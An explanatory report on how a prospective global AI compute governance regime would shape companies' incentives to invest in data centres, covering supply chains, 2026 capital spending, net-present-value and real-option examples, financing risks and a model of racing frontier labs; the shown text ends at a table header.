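# Incentives for Industry Investment in Computing Power Under a Global AI Governance Regime

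## What computing power is, who builds it and how it is governed

Computing power for AI, or compute for short, means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, the data centres that house those chips, and the electricity they use. Private companies build most of it because they expect to earn money from it. Compute governance means using control over compute, or knowledge about it, to steer how people develop and use AI. Governments already do this piecemeal, through export controls on chips, subsidies for chip factories and reporting duties for very large models. A global regime would bind many countries to common rules, for instance on how large a training run may be or who must have access to capacity. No such regime exists as of December 2026. Its designers would have to consider the companies that pay for the hardware, since rules that change what data centres earn also change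 companies' incentive to build more.

### Training, inference and FLOP

Developers use compute in two main ways, training and inference. In training, a computer adjusts billions of numerical settings, called parameters, until the model's outputs better fit a large body of data. Inference is the running of the finished model, which happens each time someone asks a chatbot a question. One training run takes vastly more computation than one answer, but a popular model gives billions of answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates by Amazon's cloud division and the chip designer Nvidia that inference makes up 80 to 90 per cent of AI workloads. Those estimates predate ChatGPT and cover a broad range of customers, so they are a poor guide to frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the most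 capable level of the day. Much the same chips are used for training and inference, so a rule aimed at training also affects equipment that earns revenue from customers.

The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Laws count the total FLOP used to train a model, while engineers rate chips and clusters by operations per second. The two are easy to confuse, and *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes the legal thresholds as rates when they are totals. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used both measures. It required reporting on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and, separately, on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running without interruption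 at exactly that speed would reach the model threshold in about twelve days, or in about a month at 40 per cent of that speed.

Companies buy so much compute because it has reliably made models better. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's error on its training task falls predictably as compute, data and model size grow. These laws predict success on particular practical tasks less well, but they have been reliable enough to justify ever larger orders. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling about every six months. The computation that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of less than 100. Nearly all the rest came from investment in larger clusters and longer runs.

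### The supply chain

The supply chain for computing power begins with the machines that make chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon. Chip designers come next. Nvidia, the largest, owns no factories. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, and Huawei is the leading designer in China. Chip factories then turn the designs into physical chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Manufacturers combine the chips with memory and networking equipment into servers, which go into data centres that need land, cooling, permits and a very large grid connection.

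Cloud providers own data centres and rent computing power to others. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market outside China. Frontier developers are at the end of the chain. Google and Meta train models largely on their own capacity, while OpenAI and Anthropic have depended mainly on other companies' capacity.

In practice these layers overlap. *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (冀, 2026), a Chinese article on technology companies acting as shadow banks, lists some of the ties. Microsoft owns 27 per cent of OpenAI and is also its largest cloud provider. Amazon invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which promised in return to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Alphabet, Google's parent, also invests in Anthropic and supplies it with chips. At a site in Ohio planned for 8 gigawatts, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank pays for construction, OpenAI is the tenant,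 and Nvidia supplies the chips and backs the lease. A rule that cuts one company's revenue will therefore also affect the finances of its landlord, supplier and shareholders, which are sometimes the same firm.

### Who pays for new capacity, and how much

*The Compute Coalition*, a June 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), put this year's spending on compute clusters by the largest US technology companies at about $670 billion, or 2 per cent of US GDP. Company results have since overtaken that figure. *Follow the CAPEX*, by the analyst Fitzgerald (2026), adds up third-quarter spending of more than $210 billion by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Their combined plans for the full year now come to $720–740 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum,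 2026) gives the same full-year plans for the two companies whose guidance it includes, about $220 billion for Amazon and $170 billion for Microsoft.

These totals cover all capital spending, some of which has nothing to do with AI. Of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division. Removing Amazon's non-AI spending alone would probably lower the full-year total by tens of billions of dollars, which would bring it closer to the Carnegie figure.

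Forecasts of capital spending are larger when they count more companies. The rating agency Moody's includes Oracle and the specialist cloud provider CoreWeave in its forecast of 1 December, reported in 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026). The market research firm TrendForce leaves out CoreWeave but includes four Chinese companies, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

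| Count | Companies | 2026 | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | Largest US technology companies | about $670 billion | – |
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | $720–740 billion | about $1 trillion |
| Moody's, in 金融界 | The same four, Oracle, CoreWeave | $800 billion | over $1 trillion |
| TrendForce, in EconoTimes | The same four, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |

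The big cloud providers can no longer pay for all this out of their own earnings, as they could until recently. Moody's compares the $800 billion with the $644 billion in cash that the same six companies generated, after dividends, in the year to June. Borrowing and share sales fill the gap. 冀, citing figures from the rating agency S&P, reports that six large US companies had raised more than $400 billion by the end of August, almost all of it for AI infrastructure. Moody's expects most of the large companies to carry the extra debt without trouble, and sees more of the risk moving to the banks, private credit funds and other investors that finance data centres. A regime's rules will have to make sense to these investors too.

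The spending also has to be repeated. Google told investors that about 65 per cent of its technical investment in the third quarter went into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35 per cent went into data centres, which have useful lives of seven to forty years. A country or company that stops investing therefore falls behind in computing power within a few years, even though its buildings last for decades.

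Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They also estimate that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic.

### Why governments can use compute as a lever

Most proposals for compute governance build on a framework from Sastry and colleagues. Nineteen people wrote the paper, several of them at OpenAI. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by four of the nineteen (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues), says that suspicion because of the OpenAI connection is healthy. The paper's central claim is that governments can control compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people), based on four properties of compute.

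Compute is detectable because large clusters draw a lot of power, need permits and power lines, and show up on satellite images, although the images don't show what runs inside. The paper's example, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the Ohio site is planned for over three hundred times as much. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut off a user, and two users cannot use the same chip at once. By contrast, nobody can take back a published algorithm, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method. Compute is quantifiable too, since inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections, whereas nobody has a good measure of research talent.

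The last property is that very few firms make the hardware, so a rule that binds those firms reaches everyone downstream. This concentration makes the rule enforceable, but it also gives the suppliers pricing power. If a regime limited that power by spreading production across many firms and countries, inspectors would have more places to watch.

These properties may weaken with time. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, and some specialised models already need little. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ operations to train. Heim and colleagues respond that only a few actors will have the most capable models for as long as extra compute keeps improving them. This is a reasonable reply for frontier models, but it is less reassuring about dangerous abilities that come to need little compute a few years after they first appear.

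Sastry and colleagues distinguish three ways to use compute in governing AI, which affect investors differently. Visibility means knowing who is using large amounts of compute and for what, through reports from cloud providers or an international register of chips. For data centre owners, this mostly means paperwork, plus some risk that commercial secrets leak. Allocation means shifting compute between users or purposes. A government might subsidise access for universities and start-ups or, more ambitiously, hold a large reserve of compute and use it to speed up or slow down AI progress. Either policy changes who earns from computing capacity and at what price. Enforcement means using compute to stop or punish violations, for example by withholding chips, building chips that can link up only in small numbers, or dividing the "start switch" for a risky training run among several parties. Enforcement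 can leave a company unable to make full use of equipment it has paid for. Much of this was speculative in 2024 (the chips with restricted links did not exist), and Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which mechanisms would be desirable.

### The rules in December 2026

Binding law on frontier AI remains national or regional, and most of it concerns disclosure. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents since January 2026. New York will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in November 2026 in *New York RAISE Act*. New York's law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a first fine would be less than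 0.2 per cent of a developer's yearly revenue. Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028. These laws are unlikely to alter a decision about a data centre that costs tens of billions of dollars.

Export controls affect investment. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the most capable AI chips to Chinese organisations; it tightened the rules a year later and has revised them since. The controls take customers away from American chip designers and give Chinese ones a protected home market, though observers disagree about how much they sped up China's existing drive for self-sufficiency. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same powers against an American developer, Anthropic, forcing it to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. In October Lawfare described the outcome as a de facto licensing system. The episode gave investors a new risk to consider,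 which is that a government can interrupt the revenue from a finished model at short notice.

Subsidies also affect investment, but they are smaller than they appear. The United States and the European Union each set aside about $50 billion for chip manufacturing over several years, an amount that the four largest American spenders now go through in about three weeks.

The broader agreements are all recent and non-binding. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws. The companies also agreed to prevent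 their systems from hacking into others' systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). Speaking to reporters the same day, Trump supported rapid data centre construction, which is not a term of the accord.

Three international initiatives followed in November. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks,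 backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A week later, the British Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

A year would be very fast. Bernabei and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for a global AI body, took eleven years to go from the first American proposal in 1946 to a statute in force. As reported, the accord and the three initiatives do not limit how much computing power a company may build, fund any computing power, or decide who may use it. So far they affect investment indirectly, through companies' and lenders' guesses about binding rules that might come later.

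Private investors fund computing power because they expect returns. A governance regime that removes those returns must find the money elsewhere or accept less capacity. Returns can also entrench the companies that earn them, because profits from one round of building help pay for the next.

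## How to calculate whether a company will build

A company deciding on a data centre weighs a large payment now against earnings that arrive over several years and may fall short. The usual tool is net present value (NPV), which is what the company expects the project to earn, discounted for time and risk, minus what it costs to build. Discounting shrinks later receipts, because investors could have earned a return elsewhere in the meantime. A positive result means that the project should do better than other investments of similar risk. The formula is:

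NPV = −I + C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + Cₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

Here, I is the building cost, C₁ to Cₙ are each year's net cash receipts, and r is the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require. To estimate a year's net cash, the company multiplies the number of chips by the 8,760 hours in a year, by the share of those hours in which the chips are busy, and by the hourly rental price. It then subtracts electricity, other running costs and taxes. A developer that uses its own chips can use the rent it would otherwise pay as the rental price.

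### Realistic values for the inputs

Two public models give values for these inputs. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's model for the Carnegie Endowment estimates the costs and revenues of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. A model by the research group Epoch AI covers only the costs, for a 1-gigawatt site in the United States. Both assume servers with Nvidia's GB200 chips and a large cloud provider as the owner. The building cost and construction times in the right-hand column come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which presents a database of large American sites.

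| Input | Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Building cost | Epoch AI's data, adjusted by country | $44 billion per gigawatt of server power |
| Share of capacity in use | 70% | 71% |
| Rental price | $10 per chip-hour at first, then falling | – |
| Chip lifetime | 4 years | 3 and 7 years as test cases |
| Electricity (US) | 7.5 cents per kWh | 8.34 cents per kWh |
| Cost of capital | about 6% a year after inflation | average for computer services firms |
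| Time to open | 22–42 months from approval to first operation | 1–3.6 years from first construction to 1 gigawatt |

Estimates of the building cost differ widely. The broker Bernstein estimated $35 billion per gigawatt and Nvidia $50–60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Some of the difference comes from what people count as a gigawatt. Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion is for a gigawatt of servers, but if the gigawatt also has to power cooling and other overheads, the cost is closer to $30 billion. About two-thirds of the money goes on computing hardware, which costs much the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour do little to help a country attract data centres.

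Revenue is the hardest input to forecast. A chip that rents for $10 an hour and is busy 70 per cent of the time earns about $61,000 a year. The $10 rate is slightly below the lowest advertised price in May 2026, which was $10.50, because large customers with long contracts pay less. On these assumptions, a 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first runs at full capacity, and perhaps only tens of millions a month by the time its owner replaces the chips. In the Carnegie model, revenue affects the site's value more than any other input does. A 5 per cent increase in revenue raises that value by about 8.5 per cent, because costs stay the same.

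Chip lifetime has a similarly large effect. Epoch AI's central estimate for the yearly cost of a 1-gigawatt site, with the building cost spread over its life, is $8.5 billion. This rises to about $13 billion if the computing hardware lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Newer chips push down the rent on older ones, so a governance regime that slowed the arrival of better hardware would lengthen the useful life of the chips companies already own.

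Electricity matters less than public debate suggests. The 1-gigawatt site would spend roughly $590 million a year on power, about 7 per cent of its total cost. This assumes Epoch AI's price and utilisation, plus 14 per cent for cooling and other overheads.

The 6 per cent cost of capital applies to a big technology company that pays with its own cash, and other companies pay more. Lenders charged between 5.75 and 8.5 per cent on most of the debt behind Anthropic's new capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

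Governments influence the opening date more than any other input. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that getting from approval to first operation takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. There is considerable uncertainty in these estimates, except for the United States. In their model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site $543 million, or about 5.5 per cent of its value. Doubling the price of electricity costs it $441 million, and losing the usual state tax breaks costs it $338 million. One extra year of delay would move the United States from second to fifth among the ten countries they compare. If one country approved data centres more slowly than its neighbours, companies would probably build elsewhere, with only slightly fewer data centres overall.

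### The example data centre

The following data centre is invented, but its proportions are realistic. It costs $40 billion, which would buy a little under a gigawatt of servers at Epoch AI's prices. It earns net cash of $16 billion in the first year, and this falls by $2 billion a year, to $8 billion in the fifth, as newer chips drive down the rent. After that it earns nothing. Its investors require a return of 12 per cent a year, a high rate that would suit a company with weaker finances than Google or Amazon. The table shows the present value of each year's net cash in billions of dollars, first with no special rules and then under three burdens. The totals come from unrounded figures.

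| Year | Net cash | Divide by | No special rules | 10% levy | One-year delay | 5% yearly closure risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.120 | 14.29 | 12.86 | 12.76 | 13.57 |
| 2 | 14 | 1.254 | 11.16 | 10.04 | 9.96 | 10.07 |
| 3 | 12 | 1.405 | 8.54 | 7.69 | 7.63 | 7.32 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.574 | 6.36 | 5.72 | 5.67 | 5.18 |
| 5 | 8 | 1.762 | 4.54 | 4.09 | 4.05 | 3.51 |
| Total | 60 | | 44.88 | 40.39 | 40.07 | 39.66 |
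| **NPV (total − 40)** | | | **+4.9** | **+0.4** | **+0.1** | **−0.3** |

Without special rules, the company builds. It receives $60 billion over five years, which is worth $44.9 billion today, so the net present value is +$4.9 billion. A 10 per cent levy on net cash takes a tenth of every receipt while the building cost stays the same, so it removes more than nine-tenths of the net present value. In the delay column, the company has already paid for everything and each receipt arrives a year late. In the last column, there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a government permanently closes the site without compensation before that year's money comes in. The chance that the site is still open in year five is 77 per cent.

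The project would still be worth building under either the levy or the delay alone, but with both, its net present value is −$3.9 billion. Regulators who assess each rule separately, perhaps in different ministries or countries, could approve several rules that are tolerable individually but together stop the project.

The cost of a delay depends heavily on when it comes. If a regulator holds up the project for a year before the company has spent anything, the calculation moves back a year and the net present value falls only from +$4.9 billion to +$4.4 billion. If the chips are already in the building, it falls by $4.8 billion, almost ten times as much. That figure assumes the chips will earn the same rent a year later. If rents fall on schedule whether or not the site is open, the company loses its best year, and the result is −$9.4 billion. The Carnegie model gives a much smaller loss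 for a year's delay, partly because it uses a lower cost of capital and a longer life for the site, and partly because companies today usually receive their chips near the end of construction. This is a strong reason for a regime that requires approval to give it before companies order hardware.

Even without a new rule, a modest fall in the rental price can erase the surplus. Suppose that running costs are $2 billion a year, so that revenue starts at $18 billion and ends at $10 billion. If the rental price is 10 per cent lower than expected in every year, revenue falls by $1.8 billion in the first year and $1 billion in the last, while running costs stay the same. The net present value drops from $4.9 billion to −$0.3 billion, the same fall as under the closure risk. Few forecasters would claim to know the price of a chip-hour in 2030 to within 10 per cent. A company that cancels a project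 and blames a new levy may be right, but outsiders will struggle to tell, because a slightly lower price forecast would have had the same effect.

### Why waiting can be worth more than building

Net present value compares building now with never building. A company can often build later instead, which is sometimes the best choice when the rules are uncertain. Economists call the right to invest later a real option.

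Suppose a government will decide within a year whether to impose a 20 per cent levy on the example data centre's net cash, and the company thinks the odds are even. If it builds now, it gains $4.9 billion without the levy and loses $4.1 billion with it, an average gain of $0.4 billion, so by the usual rule it should build. If it waits a year, it can choose to build only if the government does not impose the levy. That gives it an even chance of gaining $4.9 billion a year later, worth $4.4 billion today, and an even chance of nothing. Waiting is therefore worth about $2.2 billion on average, more than five times as much as building now.

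If a levy of 10 per cent were certain, the burden would be the same on average, but the company would build immediately because it would learn nothing by waiting. The delay therefore comes entirely from the uncertainty. A government that wants data centres built may do better to announce a firm levy than to spend years debating a larger one that it might never impose.

Waiting has this value only because the company could not get its money back. If it could resell the site for close to $40 billion after bad news, it would lose little by building early. But the resale price would probably be low then, because a rule that hurts one owner also hurts the likely buyers.

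Companies do negotiate ways to exit their commitments. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can cancel with ninety days' notice (capefearadvisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). Anthropic disclosed $895 billion in future commitments in November, of which $213.8 billion, just under a quarter, came with conditions or termination rights (Radar Digital, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*, 2026). Reuters counted at least $518 billion of planned spending with six partners over a decade, largely under deals that cannot be cancelled (*Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, carried by KSL). Anthropic has evidently given up most of its freedom to wait, presumably because its suppliers wanted firm orders and it wanted the capacity.

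The example leaves out the losses that waiting can cause. If competitors won enough customers during a one-year wait to cut the project's receipts by about 9 per cent, the advantage of waiting would disappear. A loss of that size is plausible in a market where companies compete for the same chips and customers.

### Why companies build when the project alone loses money

A company may accept a loss on a data centre if the site protects or raises its earnings elsewhere. Under the 5 per cent closure risk, the data centre in the example would lose $0.3 billion, so a benefit of $0.4 billion elsewhere in the business would justify building it.

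One such benefit is a secure supply of scarce inputs. GE Vernova has sold all the gas turbines it can make up to the end of 2028, and a company that postpones its order goes to the back of the queue. Developers also request grid connections that they may never use. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy that two-thirds of data centre power requests disappear once developers have to pay for them. A request that costs almost nothing gives a developer the option to use a site later, but it delays everyone behind it in the queue.

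Companies also compete for scarce customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic lacked the servers to meet demand and that its paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. AI developers often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand there will be. If they buy too much, their margins shrink, but if they buy too little, customers leave for a competitor and may not come back. A company that fears losing customers more than it fears idle chips will build more than the expected rent alone would justify.

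An established company may also want to keep rivals out. Suppose it earns $10 billion a year alone, and a newcomer with access to the last available site would push prices down until each earned $4 billion. The newcomer would pay up to $4 billion a year for the site. The established company would pay up to $6 billion, the amount it would otherwise lose, and would gain by buying the site even if it left the chips idle. Companies do not announce this motive, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from confidence about future demand. It is strongest when capacity is scarce, as it is now.

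The largest possible benefit is a lead in AI. More computing power means better models, which bring in customers and revenue and help the developer's researchers build the next generation. Investors value this lead very highly. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, although it was making heavy losses. If one more data centre raised a company's chance of winning a trillion-dollar position by a tenth of a percentage point, that alone would be worth $1 billion. Competitors reason the same way, and much of the gain cancels out when they all build, so economists model the situation as a race.

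Some companies have more of these motives than others. An independent owner who only collects rent decides almost entirely on net present value, and will stop building when it turns negative. A large developer with customers to keep and a lead to defend may carry on. A rule that makes data centres slightly unprofitable could therefore leave construction to the companies whose dominance the regime was supposed to limit.

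### Who carries the debt

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent computing power, so their investment consists largely of commitments to future payments. Anthropic's stock-market filing in early November listed $895.4 billion of these commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that an amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, with some payments running until 2045. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September, slightly more than a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year. The total excludes a further $150–175 billion in estimated payments for computing power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).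 Anthropic can meet these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors cover the difference.

OpenAI is further from covering its costs. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the company had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.10 for every dollar it took in. The loss had been $10.1 billion the quarter before, but revenue was growing faster. Anthropic's operating loss was much smaller, at $567 million, although the two companies count sales through partners differently. Losses like these mean that outside investors are paying for part of the computing power, so whether a company builds depends partly on how long they are willing to fund losses. Individual data centres may still be profitable, because the losses also include research and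 the training of models that have yet to earn anything.

Lenders have found ways to finance companies with such short records. In the case Epoch AI examined, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money as the equipment arrives, owns the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money from the chips, and Broadcom, a supplier that profits from the sale, covers much of the remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Most of the lenders with Broadcom's protection accepted 5.75 per cent interest. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion, who have no such protection and are repaid last, wanted 8.5 per cent. If the example data centre's cost of capital rose by the same 2.75 percentage points, its net present value would fall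 from +4.9 to +2.3. Another $15.2 billion of loans pays for five data centre projects for Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses on those loans if the tenant, a cloud company called Fluidstack, stops paying rent.

Such guarantees make borrowing cheaper but spread the damage if something goes wrong. On 26 November, the Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making trouble in one place more likely to spread. Broadcom's promise to back a loan that pays for chips it helps to supply seems a fair example of circular financing. The Bank expected large technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8 per cent of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's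 *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank put these companies' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). That figure includes leases, guarantees and purchase commitments as well as debt, so much of it would fall due only over many years or if a partner failed.

A regime that suspended one developer's models could trigger some of these guarantees. Chip suppliers, landlords and lenders in countries that had no part in the decision would then bear the loss, and would probably demand a higher return on the next project.

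### What holds investment back

For large American companies in 2026, power is the tightest limit. The typical new US power plant that received grid approval in 2024 had waited thirty months for it and needed almost three more years to start operating. A large transformer takes more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five. Data centres can wait up to seven years for a grid connection in Northern Virginia and Germany, and up to ten in the Netherlands. Many developers burn gas on site in the meantime, which can save a year or more but costs more than grid power and works poorly for the largest sites. One Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy that any site with available power would find customers, "whatever the power costs".

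Regulation of land, emissions and electricity grids causes part of this delay. Officials can shorten it when they choose to. For example, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of the application. Existing laws on frontier AI have no visible effect on construction. Fear of stricter rules may have postponed some projects, for the reasons in the levy example, but this would be hard to detect while the largest companies are raising their spending so quickly.

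Sources disagree about whether finance is also a limit. The Information, introducing a discussion among executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, called capital the main bottleneck, ahead of computing power itself. Epoch AI disagrees, at least for the near term. It notes that Anthropic announced its $50 billion building programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and that lenders have since supplied nearly the full $50 billion. Both may be right about the companies they discuss. Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda are specialist cloud providers that have to borrow on their own credit. Anthropic had backing from Google and Broadcom, and its revenue then grew fivefold in five months, so its case overstates how willing lenders are in general.

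Finance is likely to become more important. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI estimated in June that the five largest spenders' capital spending was growing by about 70 per cent a year and their operating cash flow by only 23 per cent. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. Interest rates have also risen since the summer, and the Bank of England described repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn.

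In China, the main shortage is chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy judge that the country has more than enough land and electricity for every AI chip it can plausibly make, and they expect its chip output in 2026 to be only 1 or 2 per cent of America's. A government rule, the American export control, does hold back investment in computing power there. A higher return would do little to increase Chinese companies' investment until they can make or buy more chips.

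A levy's effect also depends on which limit is tightest. While power is scarce, customers bid up the rent on sites that have it, so a levy mostly reduces owners' profits. Once power is easier to get, or lenders become more cautious, more projects will have margins as thin as the example's, and the same levy will determine whether companies build them.

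## How to decide which investment is worth protecting

Net present value measures what a data centre is worth to its investors. The data centre may be worth more or less to everyone else, and a regime should take the difference into account. If a rule stops a project that would have benefited the public, the loss is larger than the investors' lost profit. But the public may lose nothing if the rule stops a project that would have made its money mainly by taking customers from rivals, or that would have exposed everyone to some danger.

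### Why private and social returns differ

Companies invest too little when much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay them. A customer may pay $20 for a service that saves $100, and competitors may copy a published method for free. Companies invest too much when their return is largely a transfer from others. A developer that spends $1 billion to take $2 billion of profit from a rival gains $1 billion, but the two companies together lose $1 billion. Companies also invest too much when the investment raises the chance of a catastrophe, because they bear only a small part of the expected harm.

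Economists disagree about which effect is larger in AI. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that companies buying compute to improve their models invest too much if and only if the profit they take from rivals exceeds the gain that software developers get from the better model without paying for it. With ordinary pricing and rivals' plans held fixed, companies always invest too little, partly because some customers switch from free models, so no competitor loses their business. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, instead assumes that the winner takes most of the market and concludes that companies commit more capital than the social return justifies. The answer therefore depends largely on the size of the reward for leading, which investors currently price very highly.

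Safety work is a clearer case of too little investment. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies one AI model to several competing businesses. A safer model saves all of them money, but the supplier has to negotiate its fee with each one, so it may collect too little of the savings to justify the work. The analysis covers ordinary errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and leaves out catastrophes.

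The example data centre shows how much private and social returns can differ. It is worth $4.9 billion to its investors. Suppose that its customers gain $6 billion more than they pay, and that $5 billion of its profit comes at rivals' expense. Its social value is then $5.9 billion, before counting any risk of catastrophe. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). At that value, an added one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that kills all 340 million Americans costs $3.4 billion, and a two-in-a-million chance would make the project's social value negative. Nobody can estimate the danger from a single data centre that precisely, so a regime cannot sort projects one at a time and needs a rule based on what people do with the computing power.

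### A model of competing labs

The most detailed attempt to separate the reasons for moving too fast comes from an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies several frontier developers, or labs, during a "takeoff period". It begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, and the lab chooses how much goes to capability research. It makes that choice once, to maximise this payoff:

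payoff = e^(−(H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N)/N) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

The first factor is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, where each H is the total danger from one lab's research over the whole period. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all the labs. The second factor discounts the reward for the T months the lab has to wait for it. The bracket is the reward, which is a commercial prize multiplied by the chance of winning it, plus the value the lab keeps if it loses.

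| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of labs | 3 |
| r | Discount rate per month | 0.25% |
| Π | Prize for the commercial leader | 3 times B |
| B | Value that each lab keeps, win or lose | – |
| π | The prize as a share of all the labs' combined value, Π/(Π + NB) | 0.5 |
| p | A lab's chance of winning the prize | 1/3 if all are level |
| κ | How much speed matters for winning: a month's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ | 0.075 |

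Suppose the three labs are level and one considers finishing a month sooner. Receiving the reward earlier is worth 0.25 per cent. The lead also raises the lab's chance of winning from 33 to about 35 per cent, which adds 2.5 per cent to its expected reward. The total gain is 2.75 per cent.

Speed has a cost because safety knowledge accumulates with time, so a lab that moves faster reaches dangerous capabilities knowing less. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the amount of danger the industry would avoid if every lab took one month longer. A single lab accounts for a third of that, so it loses only V/3 by speeding up. It keeps speeding up until V/3 equals 2.75 per cent, which means that V equals about 8.3 per cent. For any number of labs, the condition is:

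V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay removes at least this much danger. In the baseline, discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points, each lab's disregard for two-thirds of the danger it creates adds 0.5, and the contest for the prize adds 7.5. If a common rule set one research share for every lab, no lab could gain on a rival and the industry would take all the danger into account. The hurdle would then be r, or 0.25 per cent, about one thirty-third of the racing hurdle.

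| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
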